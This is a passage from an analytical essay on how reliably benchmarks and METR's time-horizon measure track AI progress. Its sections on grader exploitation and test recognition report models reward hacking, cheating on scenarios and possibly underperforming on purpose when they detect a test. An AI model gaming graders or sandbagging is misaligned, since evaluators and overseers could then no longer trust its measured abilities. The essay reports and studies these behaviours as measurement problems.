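The models practised on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before taking MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions before taking GSM8K. Each model went through each set three times. Some older models that had scored at the level of guessing gained more than ten points, while newer models gained little. Afterwards, the gap between older and newer models was about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

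The same correction worked less evenly on five other tests, for which the team reused the practice material they already had.

| Test | Newer models' lead before (points) | Size of the gap after (points) | Still statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
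| MuSR (reasoning puzzles) | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions) | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

Newer models kept two-thirds of their lead on MMLU Pro and four-fifths on MATH, possibly because the practice was a poor match for these tests. MMLU Pro questions have ten possible answers, while most of the practice questions had four. When the team cut MMLU Pro to four answers, the lead shrank from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The team suggests that the notation in MATH differed too much from the practice problems, but did not test this. It is also possible that newer models really were better at hard mathematics.

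The main result held under several checks. Moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference. Among another 36 models, tuned as chatbots or to follow instructions, equal practice cut the newer models' lead from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K. When the base models were divided by language instead of date, those trained on both Chinese and English led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and equal practice removed that lead too.

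The GSM8K result is less precise than the half-point gap suggests. In a separate causal analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the part of the lead that practice does not explain at 0.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2. That is compatible with a real lead of up to about six points. The MMLU estimate was −0.4, with a standard error of 0.9, which is compatible with only a much smaller one.

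Part of the upward trend in capability remains after the correction, because corrected scores still rise with training compute and developers have kept increasing compute. But the advantage of newer models over older ones at the same compute nearly disappears. The team also drew a line through the best score at each level of compute and measured how far newer models had raised it. After the correction, the improvement was a sixth of its former size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

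### What the practice taught

Newer models might have led on MMLU because its questions had leaked. To test this, the team changed the format of the questions but not their content. In the usual MMLU format, the model sees four lettered answers and picks one. In a *cloze* format, it sees only the question, and the tester checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

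The newer models had no significant lead on ARC and HellaSwag, two other tests that normally use the cloze format. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Converting MMLU to cloze format cut their lead on that test to 0.8 points. A model that had memorised leaked answers should have scored higher in both formats. At equal compute, then, the newer models had hardly any more knowledge than the older ones, and most of their lead on MMLU came from being better at choosing between lettered options.

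Fresh questions are the usual remedy for leaks, but they don't remove the advantage from practice on similar tasks. The makers of the leaderboard that introduced GPQA and MuSR chose those two benchmarks partly because they believed neither had leaked, yet newer models led on both until every model had the same practice. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) similarly reports that, for models that forecast numerical series, an advantage from familiarity gained in pretraining persisted on data newer than any of the models.

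### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Small models score no better than guessing on MMLU, but beyond a certain amount of training compute, scores start to climb steeply. Researchers call this *emergence*. It makes forecasting difficult because small models' scores don't help predict how larger models will perform.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the older models increasing amounts of practice and recorded how much training compute a model needed before its scores began to climb. On MMLU, the climb began at 1.3 × 10²² operations without practice, about the compute used to train Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions it began at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about the level of Pythia 410M, which used less than a tenth of the compute. On GSM8K, the starting point fell from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ after 320,000 practice problems. Practice also brought the MMLU scores closer to a straight line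 when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The line explained 63% of the variation between models before practice and 95% after.

An earlier explanation held that emergence comes from all-or-nothing marking, and that a measure giving partial credit for confidence in the right answer would show smooth progress. The jump on MMLU remained when the team used such a measure. Small models apparently had some relevant knowledge but could not show it until they had learned the format. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits this account. Among models trained further after pretraining, the best scores rise steadily with compute, whereas a larger base model quite often scores below a smaller one.

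Some apparent jumps in a capability trend may therefore mark when developers began to train for a kind of test. The underlying ability could have been growing steadily for years.

### When the correction removes real progress

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard practice on test-like tasks as cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there, but the organisers did not ban such training afterwards, and it became a normal way to prepare. Giving models equal practice before the test is meant to make the comparison fair in the same way.

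But comparing models' potential fairly is different from measuring what they can do. Someone who needs mathematics problems solved is better off with a model that has practised them, even if an older model could have learned the same thing. On this view, the newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K was real progress, and the correction hides it by giving the older models the practice they lacked.

I think this objection is right about GSM8K and mostly wrong about MMLU. Six hundred thousand worked problems teach a good deal of mathematics as well as the style of a test. Older models caught up after extra training that took very little compute compared with pretraining, but that doesn't show the improvement was illusory. People read MMLU scores as a measure of knowledge, however, and the cloze results show that the newer models' lead came mainly from handling the multiple-choice format, a skill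 few users need.

Even a real gain from practice can distort a forecast. Additional practice helps less and less, so most of the gain comes when developers first adopt it. A trend line fitted across that period extends the same rise into later years, and it will be too steep unless developers keep finding new kinds of practice that work as well.

### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

If practice on test-like tasks builds general ability, scores should also rise on tasks that developers did not train for. If it builds a narrow skill, scores should rise only on the practised kind of task, and the gain is useful only if people need that kind of task done.

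Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) ran this test on programming in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They took seven public models that other teams had made by training Qwen models on recordings of AI agents fixing SWE-bench-style bugs. This training had raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 13 to 33 points. For the new tasks they used Django, the project that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so that even a fairly narrow skill had a good chance of carrying over. The three Django tests asked the models to write a function from its description, complete a half-written one, and find and repair a broken one. A fourth test, LiveCodeBench, had unrelated programming puzzles.

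Scores improved in 10 of the 28 comparisons with the original Qwen models and fell in 18. Six of the seven models got worse at repairing broken functions, the task that most resembles fixing bugs. When the team itself trained models on one of the three Django tasks, the score on that task always rose, by 5 to 23 points, but scores on the other tests fell in 13 of 18 cases.

This is good evidence that narrow practice can raise a benchmark score without improving programming in general. It is weaker evidence about the leading models. Each model had one attempt per task, so the small changes may be noise, and two of the seven sometimes failed to follow the instructions. The models had also learned to work step by step with tools, which the new tests did not provide. Most importantly, they were small models with one kind of extra training, while leading developers train on many kinds of task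 at once. Shibaev and colleagues regard gains across a broad range of tests, including some outside programming, as stronger evidence of real progress.

In a test of more recent models, most of the score carried over to altered tasks. The original tasks came from DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that people wrote from scratch to limit leaks, according to Epoch AI. A variant called MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%, so both kept about four-fifths of their scores.

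The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points overstate the effect of familiarity if the changes also made the tasks harder. They understate it if practice on the originals also helps with the altered versions, which is likely because the tasks are still similar. Without results for older models, it is also unclear whether the effect has grown.

### Replications of the equal-practice correction

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training each model on each benchmark's own practice set. They measured how closely the benchmarks agreed on the models' ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about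 76% of the time without the training and 88% with it.

Unequal practice therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement between benchmarks. Before the extra training, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the base models predicted text written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. The ranking on that measure closely matched the benchmark rankings after practice, with an average τ of 0.78, so the extra training did not simply create the new agreement. Even so, they describe the corrected score as a measure of *potential* and recommend the ordinary score for judging whether a model is ready to use.

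The correction is hard to apply to the models that define the frontier capability trend. Many newer benchmarks have no practice set, and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to train their models. The choice of practice material also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

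Competition gives developers a reason to keep practising. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, modelled a benchmark as a game in which developers can spend resources to raise their scores. They proved that under current rules the game has no stable outcome, because some developer can always do better by changing its plan. If the benchmark's designer tunes every model before testing it, the game has, under mild conditions, a single stable outcome that ranks the models by their underlying quality.

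### Tasks that a program can mark

Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the time-horizon study, pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that this problem is hard to avoid in any automatically marked test. Developers now train models extensively by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Any task that a program can mark can be used for this training. To keep such a task from overstating models' abilities, test makers would have to make it more realistic than the developers' training environments, which Kwa considers difficult.

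Much real work has no such marking program. For example, a report may need to persuade a particular client, or a software change may need to suit colleagues' unwritten plans. If models improve faster on gradable tasks than on work like this, a trend based on gradable tasks overstates progress on the rest. Kwa's argument implies the direction of this error but not its size.

Wang and Heckel provide some evidence of how large this effect is in mathematics. They compared Qwen base models with versions that various teams had trained to reason, many of them by reinforcement learning. In published results for the 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained every model with reinforcement learning, first on one problem with its answer and then on the test questions without their answers, where they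 rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. After this training, the gap almost disappeared. To check that the models had not just adapted to those questions, they trained on half of a test and found nearly the same scores on the other half.

One group, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead. Some training for reasoning thus adds something that a short course of practice cannot. The comparison covers only small models on mathematics. The correction is itself reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows how easily a base model can acquire the skill, not that the skill is useless.

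Skills learned from automatic marking can also be narrow. Pyatkin and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to follow a small set of checkable instructions did poorly with new kinds of instruction, according to *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026).

The time-horizon trend overstates the rate of progress on other kinds of work only if models' advantage on gradable tasks has grown. Suppose that over two years this advantage grew from nothing to a doubling of the newest model's horizon. METR's doubling time of 131 days on its own tasks would then correspond to about 160 days on work that a program can't grade, which is slower but still fast.

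## Are old and new models tested under the same conditions?

A capability trend needs scores for both old and new models, and the old scores are often less reliable. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis averages ten benchmarks into an *Intelligence Index*. For some models, especially older ones, it labelled the index score an estimate and said that an independent test would follow. People who use the index to measure progress may therefore be comparing test results for new models with estimates for old ones.

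### Estimated scores at the start of a trend

A December 2025 forum post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used the index to estimate how fast the training compute needed to reach a given ability was falling. For each index score in a series (5, 10, 15 and so on), it picked out the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. A weighted average of the lines gave a fall of about 60-fold a year, and the median line gave 16-fold. The best-known earlier estimate, which covered only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, was threefold a year.

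The author listed the estimated scores as a limitation of the post. They stayed in the analysis because Artificial Analysis did not mark them clearly in its data feed. Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI replied that this limitation deserved more attention, because the early parts of the trend lines came from a source nobody knew anything about.

An error in an early model's score can change the estimated rate of progress. Suppose five models come out six months apart with true scores of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, a rise of 10 points a year. If the oldest model's recorded score is 5 points too low, the fitted line rises by 12 points a year. If it is 5 points too high, the line rises by 8. The same error in the middle model's score leaves the slope unchanged, because that model was released at the average release date.

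In the forum post, a wrong score could have a larger effect, because a model's score determines which lines it belongs to. GPT-4, from March 2023, has an index score of 21.5 and starts the line for a score of 20, which falls 8.6-fold a year. The line for a score of 25 starts only in July 2024 and falls 210-fold a year. If GPT-4's true score were 25, that line would start 16 months earlier and probably be much less steep.

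The author answered Edelman that the estimated scores looked reasonable, and that the results were similar for models released since July 2024, most of which Artificial Analysis had tested itself. The weighted average for these models was about 70-fold a year and the median about 17-fold. This shows that the estimated scores were not needed to produce the fast rate, but not that they were harmless, because leaving out an old model is different from scoring it correctly. If GPT-4 belonged on the line for 25, dropping it would leave that line just as steep.

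### Scaffolds and tools

Even when testers run every model themselves, they rarely use the same set-up for years. On programming tests, the scaffold matters most. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. For comparison, the best score on that test rose by six points in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it.

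METR found much less difference on its own tasks. Many people had suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds held models back, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds they sell to programmers. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them:

- Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.
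- GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, which has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before it carries out the best one.

METR then resampled the results many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Codex was if anything worse than Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

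The result surprised some readers. In the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, an essay about the limits of METR's benchmark, its author was still trying to make sense of the result. METR's explanation is that programmers use Codex and Claude Code interactively and often check the work, whereas its tests run without a person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed its four-step plan, identified the solution as poor and submitted it anyway.

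The two findings are compatible because Epoch AI reports the largest gap it found between scaffolds, one of which may have been bad, while METR compared scaffolds that were all fairly good. METR also picks a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, which makes a model less likely to score badly because of an unsuitable scaffold. But Epoch AI points out that fitting the scaffold to each model makes direct comparisons harder and can tune the set-up to the test. METR reduces the risk of tuning to the test by keeping the practice tasks separate from the scored ones.

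A poor scaffold can distort the trend even if testers use it for every model. Epoch AI finds that the choice of scaffold matters more for weaker models. A poor one would therefore lower the old models' scores more than the new models', making progress look faster than it was.

Tools also improve over time. According to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a secondary account, Epoch AI gave models a better command line, text editor and patching tool in its tests, and removed tasks whose results varied between runs. Such upgrades are welcome, but they create a jump in the trend unless testers also rerun the old models, which they often can't do. After METR changed its tasks and test software, its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. As the personal blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks*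 warns, developers who announce a new model may also compare its new score with a competitor's score from months earlier, although the benchmark may have changed in between.

### Reasoning effort, tokens and attempts

Many recent models can do more or less reasoning before they answer. A commenter on the forum post noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the Intelligence Index with reasoning switched on and 41 with it off. The model and its release date are the same in both cases, so the nine-point difference comes from the setting alone.

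The post used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort. It acknowledged that this makes recent models appear to need less computing power to train than they would in a like-for-like comparison, because they replace some of the computing power used in training with computing power used in answering. Its comparison of two Qwen models illustrates this substitution.

| | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning |
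|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²³ |
| Tokens written during the index tests | 8.5 million | about 60 million |
| Approximate cost of those tokens | $3.40 | $38 |

The newer model used about an eleventh of the training compute and did better on the tests, but answering the questions cost about 11 times as much. The cost figure is rough because prices vary widely between providers.

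Newer models write much more than older ones, so a token limit that was high enough for an old model can be too low for a new one. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA, and that some companies offering the model set a lower limit. Using the same token limit for all models can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

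A high enough limit has no such effect. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per run but worried that this was too little for Claude Code. It repeated the test with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed in a preliminary estimate.

Extra attempts can raise a model's score when testers count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate across all runs was about 50%. Counting a task as solved after one success in METR's six runs would raise the rate to about 67%. Some developers run several copies of a model in parallel and submit the answer the copies agree on. Comparing such results for new models with single attempts by old ones would overstate the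 rate of progress.

### When a larger budget is part of progress

Whether a bigger budget makes a comparison unfair depends on what the trend is meant to measure. If it is meant to show the most that AI can do at each date, every model should get as large a budget as helps it. If a new model can work usefully through 10 million tokens and an old one stops making progress after 100,000, the ability to use the larger budget is part of the new model's capability.

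The comparison is unequal if the old model was tested with a smaller token budget but could have used the larger one. Testers can check this by retesting the old model with the larger budget. If its score rises, part of the apparent progress came from the budget, but if its score stays the same, the extra tokens don't explain the gap between the models.

METR ran a similar test with a budget set in money instead of tokens. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had competed since 2024. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. The older models could not turn the same budget into results, so a larger one would not have closed the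 gap. However, the gains were small and came from a single task.

Measuring how much more a user gets for the same money requires a different trend, with cost held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected past and present prices of running benchmarks. They found that, for the leading models, the price of reaching a given score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or software engineering fell by a factor of five to ten each year. They warn that ordinary benchmark scores can distort estimates of progress per dollar, since the highest scores may come from very expensive runs.

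The forum discussion was partly about this choice. The post's author thought the cost of answering mattered little because it is usually small compared with what people can afford. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that training compute used to be a good stand-in for the cost of a capability but no longer is because of reasoning models, and that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks now worth paying for. Shah's objection is strong against the claim that the same ability has become 60 times cheaper each year, but weaker against the claim that a developer needs far less training compute to reach a given score, which is what the post measured.

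### Software between the tester and the model

Most testers reach a model through an interface run by its developer or by another company that hosts it, and this interface can lower the model's score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, through the company's own interface than through the standard one. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface.

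Epoch AI tested several openly available models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, keeping everything else the same. Every model's score differed between hosts. Some hosts returned empty or shortened answers, and some refused requests when they received too many. One ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels.

Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers to measure the hosts. It normally reruns failed questions for its published scores, so these figures show how inaccurate a careless test can be and don't measure the error in those scores.

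Hosting providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI says this is common, because new models often launch with bugs that people fix over the following weeks. But testers want results as soon as a model appears, so the newest scores may be too low and hide recent progress until someone repeats the tests.

### Developers' own scores

Developers know their models well and can choose favourable settings, so the scores they report may be higher than independent ones. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and the model averaged 55%, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not say which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompts.

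A gap that large seems to be unusual on this test. Epoch AI later concluded that developers' GPQA scores match independent results. In one check, it took the best model from each developer for which it had its own results, and tested whether the reported score differed significantly from those results. The standard error was 2 to 3 points, so the check could detect only gaps larger than about 4 to 6 points, and scores routinely reported 3 points too high would have gone unnoticed.

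Testing conditions can differ more on programming tests. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical problems with the other 23. A model that solves 70% of the 477 would score 66.8% on the full set if it failed all 23, and 71.4% if it solved them all.

Mixing the two kinds of score affects the trend if the mixture changes over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the index's data as combining Epoch AI's own runs, which have consistent settings, with results from elsewhere. Suppose that in the example of five models, the first four scores are independent and the newest comes from its developer and is 4 points too high. The slope rises from 10 points a year to 11.6, and the gain over the last six months appears to be 9 points instead of 5. This apparent acceleration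 lasts until an independent score replaces the developer's.

### Runs that exploit the grader

Testers have to decide how to count a reward hack, in which a model passes without properly doing the task. METR treats it as a failure, which is reasonable because the model did not do what the task required. But this may understate the capability of a model that could have solved the task properly. Counting the run as a success overstates capability if the model had no other way to pass.

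Whether runs flagged for cheating counted as failures or successes made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with ReAct. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if the flagged runs counted as failures. If they counted as successes, it was over 16 hours, the upper limit of the range METR considers reliable. The two estimates therefore differ by at least half a doubling, or about two months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

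A consistent rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because testers can apply it only to the cheating they detect. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so two testers could find different rates for the same model.

Cheating rates vary widely among current models, so they don't simply rise with release date. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company that counted how often models exploited flaws in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but above 10% for some other current models, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures can't be compared directly with METR's because they come from a different test. If cheating peaked among the leading models in mid-2026 and testers missed much of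 it, the trend in AI progress would look too steep up to that point and too flat afterwards.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because something in its instructions or surroundings indicates a test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI systems are typically aware of being tested and that they behave better during tests. This mainly concerns tests of conduct, such as whether a model breaks rules. But METR adds that capable models might also deliberately underperform on other tests, and it has improved the automatic monitors that look for this.

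If newer models recognise tests more often and sometimes hold back, their measured capability is too low and the trend too flat. But models might instead work more carefully in a test than in ordinary use, which would make the measured capability too high and the trend too steep. METR does not estimate either effect on capability scores. There is so far no basis for correcting the trend in either direction.

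### A changing condition that adds only noise

A test condition can change every day and clearly affect scores without changing the slope of the trend. Many AI services insert the current date into the *system prompt*, the usually hidden instructions a model receives before the user's question. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine openly available models with every date in 2024, changing nothing else and using multiple-choice questions that didn't depend on the date.

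Changing the date given to a model changed its accuracy by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 points on GSM8K. Moving the date from 26 to 27 June swapped the top two models on MMLU. GPT-5.1 receives the real date from OpenAI's servers, and its scores varied by up to 4 points over one week in December 2025.

These are differences between extremes, and most dates had little effect on scores. For the small Llama 3.1 model on MMLU, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of the average score, about the same as the variation from changing the order of the answer options.

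Models were no more or less accurate with later dates than with earlier ones. Across 27 combinations of model and multiple-choice test, the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. Different models also did not tend to score higher with the same dates. On a given date, two models were both above or both below their yearly averages 51% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

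The date in the prompt therefore adds scatter to a capability trend but, unlike a scaffold that improves every year, gives no reason to expect a bias. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues varied the date only within 2024, so they did not test whether a model does worse when the date in the prompt is several years after its training, as it is when someone retests an old model today.

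## Why do measurements become less reliable for the strongest models?

A test measures a model most precisely when the model passes some tasks and fails others. The strongest models fail few tasks, so their results depend heavily on the handful of hard tasks left, on faults in the test and on choices in the analysis. On a test with a percentage score, this usually makes recent progress look slower than it is. On METR's time horizon, which has no maximum, the shortage of hard tasks has probably made the newest models look stronger than they are.

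### Saturation and wrong answer keys

MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, is a typical case of saturation. Lee gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Scores rose 42.5 points in the first three years and 3.8 in the next two, and developers then stopped reporting the test.

Gains on MMLU have slowed partly because no model can score above 100%. GPT-3's successors had 56 points to gain, and GPT-4's had fewer than 14. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which lowers the limit further, and Lee concludes that a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. The leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and he thinks differences within that range could be random noise.

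The simplest kind of error is a wrong *answer key* (the answer that the marker counts as correct). If 5% of a test's keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Suppose five models come out one after another, each making half as many mistakes as the one before. If we ignore the few cases where a model's mistake matches a wrong key, each model's measured score is 0.95 times its true score.

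| Model | True score | Measured score | True fall in mistakes since the last model | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84% | 79.8% | | |
| Second | 92% | 87.4% | 50% | 38% |
| Third | 96% | 91.2% | 50% | 30% |
| Fourth | 98% | 93.1% | 50% | 22% |
| Fifth | 99% | 94.1% | 50% | 14% |

The models' actual mistakes halve each time, but the measured fall shrinks from 38% to 14% because the 5% of questions with wrong keys account for a growing share of the apparent mistakes. The wrong keys reduce every gain in percentage points by one twentieth, so they barely distort a chart of raw scores until the line flattens at 95% and readers mistake the limit of the test for a limit of the models. They distort the results more when an analyst converts scores to a scale that gives credit for halving the mistakes.

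Chance makes the last gains even harder to detect. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 94% has a standard error of about 0.75 points, and the fifth model's measured gain is only 0.95 points.

### How many answer keys are wrong?

Faults seem to be common in current benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used a purpose-built AI agent to inspect individual tasks from 168 benchmarks in nine fields. The agent found critical faults in more than 25.7% of the tasks, and expert reviews and independent bug reports supported its judgements.

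The figure includes ambiguous instructions and software conflicts as well as wrong answers, and a model can sometimes pass a faulty task, so a perfect model wouldn't necessarily score 74% on a typical test. But the figure is of the same order as OpenAI's counts for the two SWE-bench tests, which were at least 16% and about 30%, and it is several times the 5% in the example.

Auditors can also find wrong keys from the pattern of models' answers. *Item response theory* is a family of statistical methods that use test-takers' answers to estimate their ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Auditors can use these estimates to find suspicious questions, such as those that strong models fail more often than weak models do. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes such a search across 114 models and seven multiple-choice and preference tests. Of the questions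 it flagged, 81% had a wrong key or one that was a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest.

Some of these errors came from older datasets, because the makers of newer tests copied the answers without checking them. A harder test that replaces a saturated one may therefore start with some of the same wrong answers.

For tests of judgement, even the number of wrong labels is uncertain. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of a test in which people had marked the better reply in each of 8,552 pairs of chatbot replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 wrong labels. When models from two other companies judged the same cases, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 wrong labels, and all three agreed on only 38. The auditors found that the models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. An analyst who wanted to correct scores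 on this test would first have to choose among these counts.

Wrong answer keys can also change how models rank. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an earlier audit of tests in which a system turns questions into database queries. Correcting the questions and reference answers changed which methods ranked highest. If a newer model overtakes an older one only after such a correction, the uncorrected trend hid progress.

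### How METR turns passes and failures into a time horizon

The curve that METR fits to each model's results is a logistic one:

chance of success = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is one half. METR fits *h* and *β* separately for each model, choosing the values that make the model's actual results most probable. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

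To estimate a model's horizon accurately, METR needs tasks much longer than the horizon as well as shorter ones. The longest tasks in its January 2026 suite take people about 30 hours. That is 30 times the horizon of a model with a one-hour horizon, and such a model fails most of the tasks above its horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, so the longest task was only 2.5 times as long. METR's published figures imply that the curve's steepness, *β*, was about 0.6 for this model. At that steepness, the model has a 37% chance of success even on a 30-hour task, so the suite had no tasks on which the fitted curve predicted near-certain failure. The estimate therefore relies on the shape of the curve over shorter tasks, and a small change in steepness can change it a lot.

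The table shows this for three invented models that differ in how often they succeed on one-hour tasks.

| Success on one-hour tasks | 50% horizon if *β* = 0.84 | 50% horizon if *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 10.1 hours |

The flatter curve doubles the strong model's horizon and halves the weak one's, although each model's success rate on one-hour tasks is unchanged. Anything that flattens all the curves therefore tends to widen the measured gap between old and new models.

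The suite has few long tasks, so single ones matter a great deal. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14 and a half hours to something like 8 or 20. (He was probably quoting the figure from before a correction that lowered it to 12.)

Repeating the tasks doesn't make the measurements much more reliable. If attempts were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would have had the same result, pass or fail, in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that they did in 83%. A model that passes a task once usually passes it again, so six attempts at one task give much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks.

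This shortage of long tasks widens METR's intervals. According to Thomas Kwa's January 2026 note for METR, the margin of error has historically been a factor of about two in each direction. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because an unusual mix of tasks tends to shift all the models' estimates in the same direction.

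### A penalty that made the curves too flat

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note by Alexander Barry of METR, examines how much the estimates depend on the analysis. It begins with a mistake that METR had just fixed. Until 3 March, the software chose the curve that maximised 10 times a measure of fit minus *β*², so it would choose a slightly flatter curve over one that fitted slightly better.

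Statisticians call such a penalty *regularisation* and often use it to keep a fit from following random noise. Here it pulled every model's steepness towards zero, and Barry saw no good reason for this. The flatter curves raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, as the invented models would suggest, and affected models in between less.

The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. This error is small compared with the confidence intervals, but the intervals could not have reflected it because METR calculated them with the same penalty in place.

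### How failing easy tasks can raise the horizon

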